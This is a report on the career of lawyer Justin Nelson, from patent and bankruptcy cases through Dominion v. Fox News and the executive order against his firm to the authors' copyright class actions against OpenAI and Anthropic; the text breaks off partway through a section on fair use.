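# The legal career of Justin Nelson, from trial practice to authors' suits against AI companies

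## Education, clerkships and early cases at Susman Godfrey

Justin A. Nelson is an American trial lawyer and a partner in the Houston office of Susman Godfrey, which handles only litigation. He was co-lead counsel for the voting machine maker Dominion Voting Systems in the defamation suit that Fox News settled for $787.5 million in 2023. He was also co-lead class counsel for the book authors whose copyright suit the AI company Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. In that class action, a few named authors sued on behalf of many others with the same claim, and the court appointed class counsel to represent them all. His earlier results came mostly from patent trials and one very large bankruptcy.

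### Training and choice of firm

Nelson attended high school in Houston, earned a B.A. from Yale in 1997 and graduated from Columbia Law School in 2000. According to his firm biography, Susman Godfrey's *Justin A. Nelson*, he won Columbia's prize for the highest academic average in the graduating class and was an articles editor of the *Columbia Law Review*. The biography is advertising, and its figures cited later in this report do not always match other accounts.

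He then took two clerkships, which are jobs, usually lasting a year, helping a judge research cases and draft opinions. Nelson clerked for Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson III of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit in 2000–2001, and for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the U.S. Supreme Court in 2002–2003. He then went into trial work, although many former Supreme Court clerks become professors, judges or appellate specialists, as he noted in *‘AI copyright litigation is as technical as patent litigation’*, a 2025 interview published by ip fray.

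Nelson spent a summer at Susman Godfrey before his first clerkship and practiced there for a year between his two clerkships, starting in September 2001. After his Supreme Court clerkship, he worked for a year at a firm in Washington, D.C., then returned to Susman Godfrey in early 2005.

Nelson told Shrake (2025), in *Asked & Answered with Susman Godfrey’s Justin Nelson*, that he went back because Susman Godfrey let junior lawyers do more. As a first-year associate in Houston, he took depositions, questioning witnesses under oath before trial, and argued summary judgment motions with $20 million or $30 million at stake. Such a motion asks the judge to decide all or part of a case without a trial because the material facts are not in real dispute, so a lawyer who loses one may never see a jury. He said midlevel partners at the Washington firm were doing less than that. He was recalling this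 some twenty years later, about a firm that he helps run and that recruits by promising such early responsibility, but the way the firm makes its money gives some reason to believe him.

### How the firm works

Stephen Susman, a Houston lawyer who had also clerked at the Supreme Court, founded the firm with Gary McGowan in 1980. The year before, Susman had won settlements totaling $550 million from makers of cardboard boxes in a price-fixing case. H. Lee Godfrey joined in 1982. The new firm had eight lawyers and took only commercial litigation, for both plaintiffs and defendants, whereas conventional large firms also draft contracts and handle mergers.

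Susman Godfrey does much of its work for contingency fees, which clients pay only if they recover money, usually as a share of the recovery. Super Lawyers' *The Laundryman Cleans Up*, a profile of Susman, credits him with pioneering a fee arrangement that rewards trial counsel for results rather than hours. Partners' pay also depends on results. *Risky Business*, an older article by Alison Frankel, reported that partners generally took home 40 to 60 percent of the fees they brought in. The firm also bills by the hour, at up to $4,000 for its top lawyers in 2026.

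Susman Godfrey said in its profile on the legal site Lawdragon that it sends one lawyer to most depositions and hearings. A firm whose income depends on results has little reason to send more people than it needs. If that is accurate, some of the lawyers who go alone have to be young, which fits Nelson's story about his first year. Depending on results also means that the firm has to choose its cases carefully. "We are betting on ourselves," Nelson told ip fray about patent suits in particular, where a plaintiff has to prove infringement and also defeat every challenge to the patent.

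Nelson now sits on the firm's executive committee. Benchmark Litigation's *Justin Nelson*, an October 2025 directory entry that largely repeats the firm's text, lists him as an adjunct professor at the University of Texas School of Law, where he teaches a course on legislation and how courts interpret statutes. He previously taught an advanced constitutional law course on the law of the political process.

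### The Washington Mutual bankruptcy

Nelson first got noticed for a case that grew out of the largest bank failure in American history. In September 2008, depositors withdrew more than $16 billion from Washington Mutual Bank in ten days. Federal regulators seized the bank and sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.88 billion plus responsibility for its deposits and other liabilities. The next day, the bank's parent company, Washington Mutual, Inc., filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company works out a plan to pay its creditors under court supervision. Shareholders are paid last in such a bankruptcy and often receive nothing.

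The parent, JPMorgan and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (the agency that had sold the bank) sued one another over, among other things, about $3.8 billion in deposit accounts and more than $5 billion in tax refunds. In March 2010 they announced a settlement, which became the basis of the parent's bankruptcy plan. The plan would pay many creditors in full and leave shareholders with nothing.

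Nelson represented the equity committee. The U.S. Trustee, the federal official who oversees bankruptcies, had appointed the committee that January to act for shareholders. The committee complained that the company was giving up valuable claims against JPMorgan and the FDIC without having properly looked into them. It asked the court to appoint an independent examiner to investigate the claims.

Judge Mary Walrath refused the equity committee's request on May 5, 2010, saying the matters had already been "investigated to death." She did so on the condition that the company and its creditors share the results of their own investigations with the shareholders. According to her later opinion for the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, *In re Washington Mutual, Inc.* (2011), they handed over some information but withheld their lawyers' analysis as work product. The committee asked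 again, and this time the U.S. Trustee asked too.

In July the company gave in to calls for an investigation. American Banker's *Washington Mutual Bows to Calls for Probe of Chapter 11 Deal* quoted Nelson as wanting "more than a whitewash." It also quoted Thomas Lauria, a lawyer for some of the bondholders, who thought the investigation was a stalling tactic. He said shareholders did not much care what an examiner found, as long as the work took long enough for them to call a meeting and vote out the board. Lauria's clients had a financial stake in the timing, because every month of delay meant more interest for senior lenders and less money for the creditors below them.

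Walrath granted the request on July 22, and the trade magazine *The American Lawyer* named Nelson its Litigator of the Week. Nelson told ip fray that he was "only a young partner" at the time.

The examiner, Joshua Hochberg, filed his final report in November. At the hearing on the plan, its supporters wanted to use the report, while the plan's opponents, including the shareholders' equity committee, moved to exclude it as hearsay. Walrath excluded it, but in January 2011 she still found the settlement fair and reasonable. She also rejected the objectors' argument that the company's lawyers had gone easy on JPMorgan because their firm represented the bank in other matters, finding no evidence for it.

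The committee lost on the main question, but Walrath still would not confirm the plan until the company corrected other defects. She rejected a revised version on September 13, 2011, which surprised many of those following the case, according to Davis Polk's *Second Washington Mutual Plan Confirmation Denial May Have Significant Impact* (2011). After mediation, the shareholders were backing a $7 billion plan by December, as Bloomberg's *WaMu Shareholders Support $7B Settlement Plan* (2011) reported. Walrath approved the final version in February 2012.

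Under that plan, the old shareholders came to own WMI Holdings, the small company that left bankruptcy. Its business was mortgage reinsurance in run-off, meaning that it managed old policies and wrote no new ones, and certain creditors put in $75 million. It issued 200 million shares, of which about 194.7 million went to its new shareholders and the rest into escrow for disputed claims. The company estimated in a securities filing that it could use about $5.97 billion of past losses to offset future taxable income. The value of those losses depended on its future profits, which makes it hard to put a dollar figure on what Nelson's clients won.

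The firm's biography quotes Walrath praising the committee for doing "a great job in getting a recovery for its constituents," which seems fair given that the 2010 plan offered shareholders nothing. It is less clear how much credit the examiner deserves, since the settlement he investigated survived into the final plan. The events of summer 2010 clearly gave the shareholders time, and they were still negotiating when the company needed their support.

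### Fractus v. Samsung

Nelson's two large patent cases both went to a jury, and in both the firm quotes a larger sum than the jury awarded. A verdict is the jury's finding. The judge then enters a judgment, a binding court order that can increase or reduce the jury's award. The parties can agree to a settlement that ends the case at any point, even after a judgment.

Fractus, a Barcelona company, designed antennas for mobile phones. Its patents covered what its inventors called "multilevel" antennas, whose shapes break down into many similar polygons so that one small antenna can work on several frequency bands. In May 2009, Fractus sued ten groups of phone makers in federal court in East Texas. All except Samsung settled before trial.

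Nelson was co-lead counsel for Fractus. The firm says he ran the case day to day and argued both summary judgment and claim construction, the stage at which a judge decides what the words of a patent mean. The two sides fought for years over the meaning of "polygon." At trial in May 2011, he questioned one of the inventors and Fractus's technical expert, and cross-examined Samsung's lead engineer and its damages expert. The jury found the patents valid, found that Samsung had infringed them willfully, and awarded $23,129,321. According to a Susman Godfrey press release, this was over 35 cents a phone, compared with the one cent Samsung had proposed.

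American patent law allows a judge to raise damages to as much as three times the verdict when the infringement was willful. In June 2012, in *Fractus, S.A. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd.*, Judge Leonard Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas added $15 million, for a total of $38,129,321. He did not think Fractus had proved that Samsung copied its designs, because the evidence was circumstantial. He raised the damages mainly because Samsung had known about the patents since 2006 without seriously investigating whether its antennas infringed them, and because it had behaved badly in the lawsuit.

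The worst of that behavior concerned Nathan Cohen, an antenna inventor whom Samsung hired as a paid consultant to help attack the patents and later tried to present to the jury as an ordinary fact witness. Weeks before trial, Cohen emailed Samsung's lawyers that he was finishing his "final report," but no report ever appeared. Samsung said Cohen had only been "mentally formulating" one, which Davis did not believe.

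Davis awarded Fractus less than the $69.4 million he could have, and he denied its requests for attorneys' fees and an injunction against Samsung's phones. On the injunction, he reasoned that Fractus had largely moved from selling phone antennas to licensing patents and that money would fully compensate it. Fractus put the total award, with interest and costs, at more than $41 million. The court later set a royalty of 60 cents on each further handset of the models in the suit, and Fractus sued again in March 2013 over other models, according to RPX's *New Fractus Suit against Samsung Seeks Expanded Royalty Base* (2013).

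Samsung appealed, Nelson argued the appeal, and the parties then settled. The firm does not give the settlement amount, so Samsung may have paid more or less than the $38 million a court ordered.

According to the firm's biography, the licenses that the other defendants took before trial were worth over $100 million in total. Fractus itself announced in July 2012 that its settlements with phone makers other than Samsung totaled nearly $70 million, including one with Motorola, which was not a defendant in this suit. With the Samsung award, the total exceeds $100 million, so the firm may have combined the two, or later payments may have made up the difference. Fractus's lower figure is safer for the licenses alone.

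### Green Mountain Glass v. Ardagh

The second patent case concerned recycled glass, which glassmakers call "cullet." Cullet of mixed colors is awkward to reuse because the colors spoil one another. Green Mountain Glass and a related company, CulChrome, held a patent on a way of chemically removing one color from the mix and strengthening another, so that a manufacturer could turn mixed scraps into amber bottles, for example. They sued the bottle maker Saint-Gobain Containers, soon renamed Ardagh Glass, in Delaware in 2014.

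The firm names Nelson as lead counsel for Green Mountain. After a five-day trial in April 2017, the jury deliberated for about three hours and found that Ardagh had willfully infringed the main patent but had not infringed a second one. Both sides roughly agreed that the case concerned 4.19 million tons of cullet, so they disputed the price per ton. Green Mountain asked for $25, or about $104 million, and Ardagh proposed $3, or about $12.5 million. The jury awarded $50,313,779, or about $12 a ton.

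In a post-trial opinion signed on March 8, 2018, Judge Gregory Sleet of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware awarded $11,974,128 in prejudgment interest in *Green Mountain Glass LLC v. Saint-Gobain Containers, Inc.*, bringing the total to about $62.3 million. Prejudgment interest compensates a patent owner for going without its royalties during the years of infringement. Susman Godfrey reports that Green Mountain received $64.5 million in October 2019, after the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the result. The remaining $2.2 million was probably interest that accrued during the appeal, but Sleet's opinion came too early to confirm this.

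Unlike Davis in Texas, Sleet added nothing to the damages as punishment, although Green Mountain asked him to triple them and the jury had again found willful infringement. He noted that Green Mountain had gone some fifteen years without repeating its accusation, and he saw no motive on Ardagh's part beyond the ordinary commercial one. He also denied attorneys' fees, describing the trial as one "at which either side could have prevailed."

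In the opinion, Sleet also reprimanded the plaintiffs' counsel. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers had finished questioning an Ardagh witness by telling him that he had just proven infringement. Sleet told the jury to disregard the remark, but the lawyer repeated it in closing argument. Sleet wrote that counsel had behaved "inappropriately and unprofessionally at this and other times during the trial," but he thought his instructions to the jury had cured the harm, and he let the verdict stand. He addressed part of the criticism to the plaintiffs' "lead counsel" without giving a name, so the opinion alone does not establish which lawyer he meant.

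### The rental car claims

According to Susman Godfrey's biography of him, Nelson also represented people who accused a large car rental company of falsely reporting them to the police for stealing its cars. The firm reports a combined "nine-figure settlement," meaning at least $100 million, for hundreds of plaintiffs. It does not name the company or say how many of the plaintiffs were Nelson's clients or how much each received.

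## Election cases and Dominion v. Fox News

### The 2018 race for attorney general

In November 2017, seven months after the Green Mountain verdict, Nelson announced that he would run for Texas attorney general as a Democrat. The Republican incumbent, Ken Paxton, had been under indictment for securities fraud since 2015. Paxton had pleaded not guilty and had won a similar federal civil case, the Austin television station KVUE reported.

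Nelson told Shrake that he ran because "no one else was stepping up" to oppose Paxton. This is consistent with the Texas Tribune (2017), which described him as Paxton's first Democratic opponent with just over a month left before the filing deadline. He had no rival in the March primary.

He also remembers running as "a lawyer's lawyer" who wanted to appeal to every party, but much of his campaign was about Paxton's indictment, which he brought up in his first press release. In October 2018 he used a television ad to ask how Paxton could enforce the law if he couldn't follow it, and he put Paxton's mugshot on billboards across the state. Paxton then bought airtime to attack him as a liberal who was soft on illegal immigration, according to The Texas Tribune's *In notable shift, Attorney General Ken Paxton begins TV offensive* (2018).

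Paxton won by about 3.6 points, with 4,193,207 votes (50.57 percent) to Nelson's 3,898,098 (47.01 percent), and a Libertarian received the rest. The Texas Secretary of State's *Race Summary Report* (2018), an unofficial tabulation from December 4, lists slightly lower totals for both men but about the same margin, 50.58 percent to 46.99.

That was close for Texas. In the same tabulation, only Beto O'Rourke's U.S. Senate race was closer among statewide contests, and Nelson received about 350,000 more votes than the Democratic candidate for governor. But Texas Democrats had a good year overall, with the closest statewide races in two decades, according to The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott clinches second term as GOP wins closest statewide races* (2018). The Democrats running for lieutenant governor and agriculture commissioner each lost by about five points to opponents who were not under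 indictment, so campaigning on his opponent's indictment may have gained Nelson only a point or two.

### Defending the 2020 results

After the 2020 presidential election, Nelson and several colleagues worked without pay for state officials whose results Donald Trump's supporters were challenging in court. Susman Godfrey names two of his clients, Arizona Secretary of State Katie Hobbs and Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers, both Democrats. The firm says he also represented Republican-controlled offices, and Nelson told Shrake much the same, but his biography does not identify them.

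Joe Biden won Arizona by a little more than ten thousand votes, and Hobbs certified the result on November 30. Two days later, a group of plaintiffs asked a federal court to set it aside. Their lawyers included Sidney Powell, who had recently been on Trump's legal team. Some of their claims concerned Arizona's Dominion Voting Systems hardware and software, according to Ohio State University's *2020 Election Updates* (2020).

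Hobbs moved to dismiss the case, asking the judge to end it before either side gathered evidence because the complaint gave the court no legal basis to act. The firm says that Nelson argued the motion. Judge Diane Humetewa dismissed the complaint six days after the plaintiffs filed it. *Bowyer v. Ducey* (Reagan, Williams and colleagues, 2023), a case study for the Federal Judicial Center, which does research for the federal courts, describes the complaint as dismissed "as without possible merit." The plaintiffs filed a notice of appeal.

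Nelson was part of a larger legal team for Hobbs. The court's order in *Bowyer v. Ducey* lists five of her lawyers from Susman Godfrey, including Stephen Shackelford of the New York office and Davida Brook of the Los Angeles office, and three from a Phoenix firm. Arizona's Republican governor, Doug Ducey, was also a defendant and had his own lawyers.

The Wisconsin work went on at the same time. Shackelford remembered working late the night before Thanksgiving on a filing to the Wisconsin Supreme Court defending the state's results. According to Nelson's biography, he was the firm's lead counsel for the governor in "a series of litigations," all successful. The biography doesn't name the cases, so his role in Wisconsin is harder to determine than his role in Arizona.

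These cases brought the firm its best-known client, Dominion, a Colorado company facing the same accusations that Powell had made in Arizona. Dominion contacted Susman Godfrey in January 2021 because of the election work, according to *Fox and Not-Quite Friends*, a magazine profile of Shackelford (Engelson, 2023). By then Dominion was struggling to keep its employees and investors. The company and the firm vetted each other, and talks with Dominion's chief executive, John Poulos, and its majority owner convinced Shackelford that the company was innocent. Nelson, Shackelford and Brook, who had all appeared for Hobbs, went on to lead Dominion's legal team.

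### What Dominion had to prove

On November 8, 2020, the day after news organizations called the election for Biden, the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo interviewed Powell on her program. Powell said Dominion's computers had been "flipping votes." Over the following weeks, Powell returned to Fox repeatedly, on Bartiromo's show and others, and the accusations grew to include kickbacks and ties to Venezuela. Strangers left Dominion's employees voicemails threatening to kill them and their children.

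Dominion sued Fox News in Delaware Superior Court in March 2021, asking for $1.6 billion in compensation plus punitive damages. Later that year it sued the parent company, Fox Corporation, and a sister company, Fox Broadcasting. Judge Eric Davis combined the two suits for a single trial.

To win, Dominion had to prove actual malice as well as a false and damaging statement. Actual malice means publishing a false statement while knowing it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and it does not require spite. The Supreme Court set this standard for defamation suits by public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964 and later extended it to public figures. It protects a broadcaster that makes an honest mistake, even a careless one.

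The rule also meant that Dominion needed evidence of what the people responsible for the disputed broadcasts knew. A skeptical message from one Fox employee proves little about a program that someone else hosted and produced.

Fox mainly argued that it had reported allegations that were newsworthy, true or not, because a sitting president and his lawyers were making them. In June 2022, Fox brought in the Chicago trial lawyer Dan Webb to lead its defense, saying he would help protect the First Amendment and a free press. Paul Clement, a former U.S. solicitor general, worked closely with him.

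### The messages and the Murdoch deposition

The two sides exchanged more than three million documents and questioned over 120 witnesses, 23 of them experts, according to *Winston Acts as Lead Trial Counsel for Fox News and Fox Corp* (2023), by Webb's firm, Winston & Strawn. Delaware's courts move quickly, and Shackelford estimated that the lawyers had fitted four or five years of litigation into two. Poulos answered questions for nearly 24 hours over three days because he did not want to put anyone else at Dominion through it.

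Fox's internal emails and texts were Dominion's best evidence. The host Tucker Carlson wrote that "Sidney Powell is lying." Another host, Dana Perino, called the allegations "total B.S." Rupert Murdoch, who chaired Fox Corporation, described claims by Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani as "really crazy stuff." Shackelford told Engelson that he had expected to find some messages like these, but not so many.

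An email that Powell forwarded to Bartiromo on November 7, the day before the first interview, was probably more useful for proving actual malice than Carlson's and Perino's messages, which showed what people around the network thought. The email showed what Bartiromo had received from Powell before putting her on the air. Its writer made unsupported accusations against Dominion and also claimed that "the wind tells me that no one can harm me." Shackelford argued that no reporter who read it should have had Powell on, or at least not without questioning her about it.

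Nelson took Murdoch's deposition. In excerpts that became public in February 2023, Murdoch denied that Fox as a company had endorsed the claim that the election was stolen, but acknowledged that some of its commentators had. He also said that he could have told Fox News to stop putting Giuliani on the air but didn't.

The firm's biography of Nelson quotes an unnamed CNN commentator who called his deposition of Fox Corporation's chairman one of the most damaging in thirty years of practice. It certainly hurt Fox in public, but its effect in court might have been less one-sided. To hold Fox Corporation liable, Dominion had to show that the parent company took part in the broadcasts. Some jurors might have thought the chairman was negligent because he could have stepped in and didn't, while others might have concluded that he wasn't involved.

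### The ruling before trial

Both sides asked for summary judgment, and Davis ruled on March 31, 2023. He found it "crystal clear" that none of the statements about Dominion were true, so the jury would not have to decide whether anyone had rigged the election. He also rejected Fox's argument that the law protected its reporting of newsworthy allegations, which removed much of its planned defense.

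The jury still had to decide actual malice, Fox Corporation's part in the broadcasts, and the amount of any damages. Dominion had wanted Davis to rule in its favor on actual malice as well, the hardest part of the case, but he would not.

Several other rulings went against Dominion. The claims against Fox Broadcasting had been dismissed in 2022. Before trial, Davis barred Dominion's lawyers from referring to the January 6 attack on the Capitol and from playing the recordings of death threats, which were probably the most vivid evidence of what the company's employees had gone through. Shackelford still described Davis as "very fair," while Webb's firm wrote that he had made "several controversial rulings."

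### The settlement

Fox settled the case for $787.5 million on April 18, 2023, after the court had sworn in the jury and just before opening statements. The jury never decided whether Fox had acted with actual malice.

Susman Godfrey called Fox's $787.5 million settlement with Dominion the largest known defamation settlement, and Bloomberg Law's *Fox Settlement Deal Is Big Win for Dominion’s Trial Lawyers* (2023) described it as the largest in history. Disney had disclosed paying $177 million beyond its insurance coverage to settle a meat producer's suit against ABC News, and that settlement was already among the biggest. Susman Godfrey's *Fox News to Pay $787.5 Million to Settle Defamation Claims* put the Dominion settlement at roughly a quarter of Fox's available cash.

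Outside the courthouse, Nelson said that the money "represents vindication and accountability." Fox said in its statement, "We acknowledge the Court's rulings finding certain claims about Dominion to be false." Fox thereby conceded what Davis had already decided but admitted nothing about what anyone at Fox knew. Webb's firm pointed out that Fox had paid less than half of what Dominion originally demanded and had avoided the expense of a trial and appeals.

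Both sides had good reasons to settle. Fox's hosts and executives would have had to testify before a jury while their own messages were shown on screen. Dominion would have had to prove actual malice, justify a claim of $1.6 billion, and then defend any award on appeal, possibly for years. Shackelford, who was about to give Dominion's opening statement, called the result bittersweet but said the decision belonged to the client. Many Dominion employees had already given depositions, and a trial would have made them testify again in public.

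### Who deserves the credit

Nelson was one of three co-lead counsel in Dominion v. Fox News. Fifteen Susman Godfrey lawyers worked on the case, nine of them partners. The three co-leads divided the work, which ranged from calculating damages to taking depositions. Nelson questioned Murdoch, and Shackelford was to speak first at trial. The trade press named all three Litigators of the Week.

Lawyers outside the firm also contributed substantially. Clare Locke, a Virginia defamation firm, was co-counsel, and Farnan, a Delaware firm, handled local practice. Rodney Smolla, a law school dean and First Amendment authority, helped with the constitutional arguments, and Shackelford credited him with a key role in the legal victories. Those arguments were important because Davis rejected Fox's newsworthiness defense, which left Fox with much less to argue at trial.

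Nelson's biography also quotes Davis as saying of the case that "this is the best lawyering I've had, ever." Davis did say this, but he was praising the lawyers on both sides. Webb's firm, which represented Fox and lost the summary judgment ruling, also quotes the remark in an advertisement for its work on the case.

Susman Godfrey's earnings from the case are not public. Shackelford would not tell Bloomberg Law the fee terms or the lawyers' share of the settlement. John O'Connor, an attorneys' fees specialist, guessed that Dominion had used a mixed arrangement, perhaps with lower hourly rates in return for a smaller share of the recovery than the usual contingency fee.

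### Other defamation cases

When the Fox case ended, Nelson, Shackelford and Brook were already leading Dominion's suits against Giuliani, Powell, the broadcasters Newsmax and One America News, the pillow manufacturer Mike Lindell and his company, and Patrick Byrne, the founder of Overstock.com. Shackelford said in 2023 that he would be "shocked" if several of the suits did not reach trial. At least three defendants settled before trial, Newsmax in August 2025 for $67 million and Giuliani and Powell the following month on confidential terms.

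In April 2024, One America News also settled with Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, and retracted a false article about him. The firm lists the settlement among Nelson's wins but does not give the amount.

Nelson has since taken a media organization's side in a dispute over what it published. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that X, Elon Musk's social network, had placed large companies' ads next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued over the report. In March 2025 Media Matters sued X, arguing that X had broken its own terms of service by suing in several countries. Nelson was representing Media Matters in that suit as of November 2025, according to Shrake.

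Representing both Dominion and Media Matters is less inconsistent than it may look, because the high standard that Dominion had to meet also protects organizations like Media Matters when companies sue them over their reporting. Nelson told Shrake that he thinks *Sullivan* mostly gets the balance right, and that a lawyer can be "so overly aggressive that you're suppressing speech."

### The executive order against the firm

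On April 9, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against Susman Godfrey, one of a series against large law firms, which he accused of, among other things, "degrading the quality of American elections." In Susman Godfrey's case, he presumably meant its work for Dominion and for election officials in 2020. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, suspended their lawyers' security clearances, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The disclosure requirement was potentially the most expensive for the firms, since it gave corporate clients a reason to find other lawyers.

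Nine other firms made deals with the administration, but Susman Godfrey sued two days after the order. Three other firms that Trump had targeted with orders also sued. Susman Godfrey hired Munger, Tolles & Olson, another litigation firm, to represent it. Nelson declined to discuss the case with Shrake.

Judge Loren AliKhan of the US District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the order temporarily on April 15, calling it a "shocking abuse of power," and permanently on June 27. In *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), she wrote that Trump had targeted the firm "based on the clients it represents and the causes it supports," and held that this was illegal retaliation that violated the First Amendment. By then, every court that had ruled on one of these orders had struck it down.

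The government appealed in August. On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department asked to drop its appeals in all four firms' cases, and Susman Godfrey announced that the government had "capitulated" and that "we won." Less than 15 hours later, the department asked to withdraw that request (Curriden, 2025, *Susman Godfrey EO Litigation Timeline*). By the end of the week, it had filed a 97-page brief defending the orders.

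Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the combined case on May 14, 2026. Barack Obama appointed two of them, and the third, Neomi Rao, worked in the first Trump administration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Trump Official, Obama Picks to Decide Big Law Orders Case* (2026). The case was still on appeal in early November, according to Michaels's *WILL THE BIG COWERING LAW FIRMS NOW STAND UP TO TRUMP* (2026), a blog post sharply critical of the firms that made deals. AliKhan's ruling protects the firm during the appeal.

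### The American Bar Association's suit

Nelson is more directly involved in a related case, in which he represents the American Bar Association, the largest national organization of lawyers, without charge. The association sued the administration in June 2025 over what it describes as a campaign to intimidate law firms. Its suit challenges the orders as a group, whereas each of the four firms sued over the order against it.

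In 2026 the two sides were fighting over evidence. The Justice Department subpoenaed the firms that had made deals, seeking their communications about the deals and depositions of their leaders, according to Law360's *DOJ Unveils Law Firm Subpoenas In ABA Docs Bid Fight*.

The department also tried to remove Nelson's firm, Susman Godfrey, from the case. It argued that the firm's lawyers might have to testify because one of the orders targeted the firm, according to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*. The request had some basis, since courts often bar lawyers from acting as advocates at a trial where they will be important witnesses. The bar association called the request another "effort to intimidate" the profession.

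By October 2026, the association had told the judge that Boris Epshteyn, a lawyer for Trump, was evading its subpoenas, and had asked for permission to serve him another way, according to Law360's *Trump Adviser Ducking Service In Exec Orders Suit, ABA Says*.

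## How Susman Godfrey came to lead authors' suits against AI companies

Seven months after Fox settled with Dominion, Nelson filed a proposed class action for one author against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft. By July 2025, one federal judge had put him in charge of the authors' cases against those two companies, and another had appointed his firm to represent a class of copyright owners against Anthropic. A lawyer who files a class action can lead it only with a judge's approval.

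### How judges choose class counsel

A lawyer needs only one willing client to file a class action, so several firms can file competing suits for the same people. The firms then either work together or ask the judge to choose among them. In a law journal article, Alissa del Riego (2025) proposes a scoring system that would limit judges' discretion and take class members' preferences into account.

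Judges make the choice under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23(g), which took effect in 2003, according to the Bolch Judicial Institute's *Guidelines and Best Practices Implementing 2018 Amendments to Rule 23 Class Action* (2018). They must consider four things:

- the work the lawyers have done to identify or investigate the claims
- their experience with class actions, other complex cases and the type of claim involved
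- their knowledge of the law
- the resources they will commit

Judges may also consider other matters, and no single factor is decisive. When several adequate lawyers apply, the rule requires the judge to appoint the one "best able to represent the interests of the class," as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana noted.

A judge normally appoints class counsel when certifying a class, which means allowing the named plaintiffs to sue for everyone in it. Before then, a judge can appoint interim class counsel to act for the proposed class, but does not have to. In one suit against OpenAI, a California judge rejected the authors' choice of interim lead counsel because they had asked too early, according to Law360's *OpenAI Case Not Ready For Lead Counsel Pick, Judge Says*.

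### Two groups of authors sue OpenAI

Other firms sued OpenAI for authors before Susman Godfrey did. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm and the lawyer Matthew Butterick sued in California on June 28, 2023. In September, Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein, a large firm that represents only plaintiffs, sued in New York with Cowan, DeBaets, Abrahams & Sheppard, a media and entertainment firm. Their clients were the Authors Guild and 17 fiction writers, including John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin. They alleged that OpenAI had copied whole books to train its large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing.

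Nonfiction was not yet covered. On November 21, 2023, Nelson sued in the same New York court on behalf of Julian Sancton, the author of a book about an Antarctic expedition, and a proposed class of nonfiction authors. The complaint quoted a ChatGPT response stating that Sancton's book was in its training data. This was weak evidence, since chatbots can give false answers about their training, but OpenAI did not disclose what it had used.

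Nelson's suit was the first authors' class action against OpenAI to also name Microsoft, according to Susman Godfrey's *Lawsuit Seeks to Hold OpenAI and Microsoft Liable for "Rampant Theft."* Microsoft had supplied the computing infrastructure, as Albergotti (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI, Microsoft sued for copyright infringement in class-action lawsuit*, but had neither designed the models nor chosen the training data. The complaint argued that, as the supplier of that infrastructure, Microsoft would have known that the data included large numbers of pirated works. Naming Microsoft also gave the authors a second, richer defendant in a week when most of OpenAI's employees were threatening to quit over the firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

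By February 2024, eleven more nonfiction writers had joined Sancton, among them Kai Bird and Stacy Schiff, and Microsoft had become a defendant in the Authors Guild's case too. The two groups of authors filed a single complaint that proposed one class for fiction and another for nonfiction. On February 6, Judge Sidney Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York appointed Lieff Cabraser, Susman Godfrey and Cowan DeBaets as interim co-lead counsel for both classes. His order in *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al* (2024) put the firms in charge of arguing the authors' positions, gathering evidence and negotiating any settlement. No party opposed the appointment.

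Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser have also worked together outside AI. They were interim co-leads in a price-fixing case over amateur telescopes, according to *Declaration of Court Appointed Class Counsel Rachel Geman and Justin A. Nelson* (Geman and Nelson, 2025), a sworn statement to the court in the Anthropic case. Geman, a partner in Lieff Cabraser's New York office, leads that firm's work for the authors.

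The New York Times sued the same companies, Microsoft and OpenAI, in a separate case on December 27, 2023. Other Susman Godfrey partners represented it, including Ian Crosby and Nelson's co-lead in the Dominion case, Davida Brook. The Times sued only for itself, over more than 10 million registered copyrights, so it did not need a class action.

### How the Anthropic suit began

The OpenAI case brought the firms their next clients. Geman told Todd (2025) in *Litigators of the Week* that the firms received "an outpouring of interest" from writers who wanted to hold other AI companies accountable. In mid-2024, a news story revealed that Anthropic had used Books3, a dataset of pirated books. Nelson said that was "what led to the case" against Anthropic. One of Anthropic's founders had downloaded 196,640 books from Books3 in early 2021, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District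 of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025).

The firms filed *Bartz v. Anthropic* in San Francisco on August 19, 2024, for the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. The 17-page complaint alleged that Anthropic had built Claude, its family of language models, with pirated books, and that it "did what any teenager could tell you is illegal."

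Susman Godfrey announced the suit as a joint filing with Lieff Cabraser and Cowan DeBaets. Judge William Alsup later wrote that Cowan DeBaets did not formally appear in the case until September 2025, so only Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser were answerable to him for almost all of the case.

Anthropic answered the complaint in October 2024 without first asking Alsup to dismiss it, and the authors' lawyers questioned a company representative about its datasets on November 8. While gathering evidence, they learned that Anthropic had also taken books from two pirate libraries, websites that offer copied books without permission. It had downloaded about five million files from Library Genesis and at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror without disclosing it publicly. Books3 had prompted the suit, but these much larger collections became the basis of the class that Alsup certified.

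### The argument about pirated copies

AI companies' main defense is fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. They compare training a model to a person learning from a book. Nelson and his colleagues Rohit Nath and Craig Smyser set out a way around that defense in "Poisoning the WeLL(M)," published in the Winter 2024 issue of The Advocate, the Texas bar's litigation journal.

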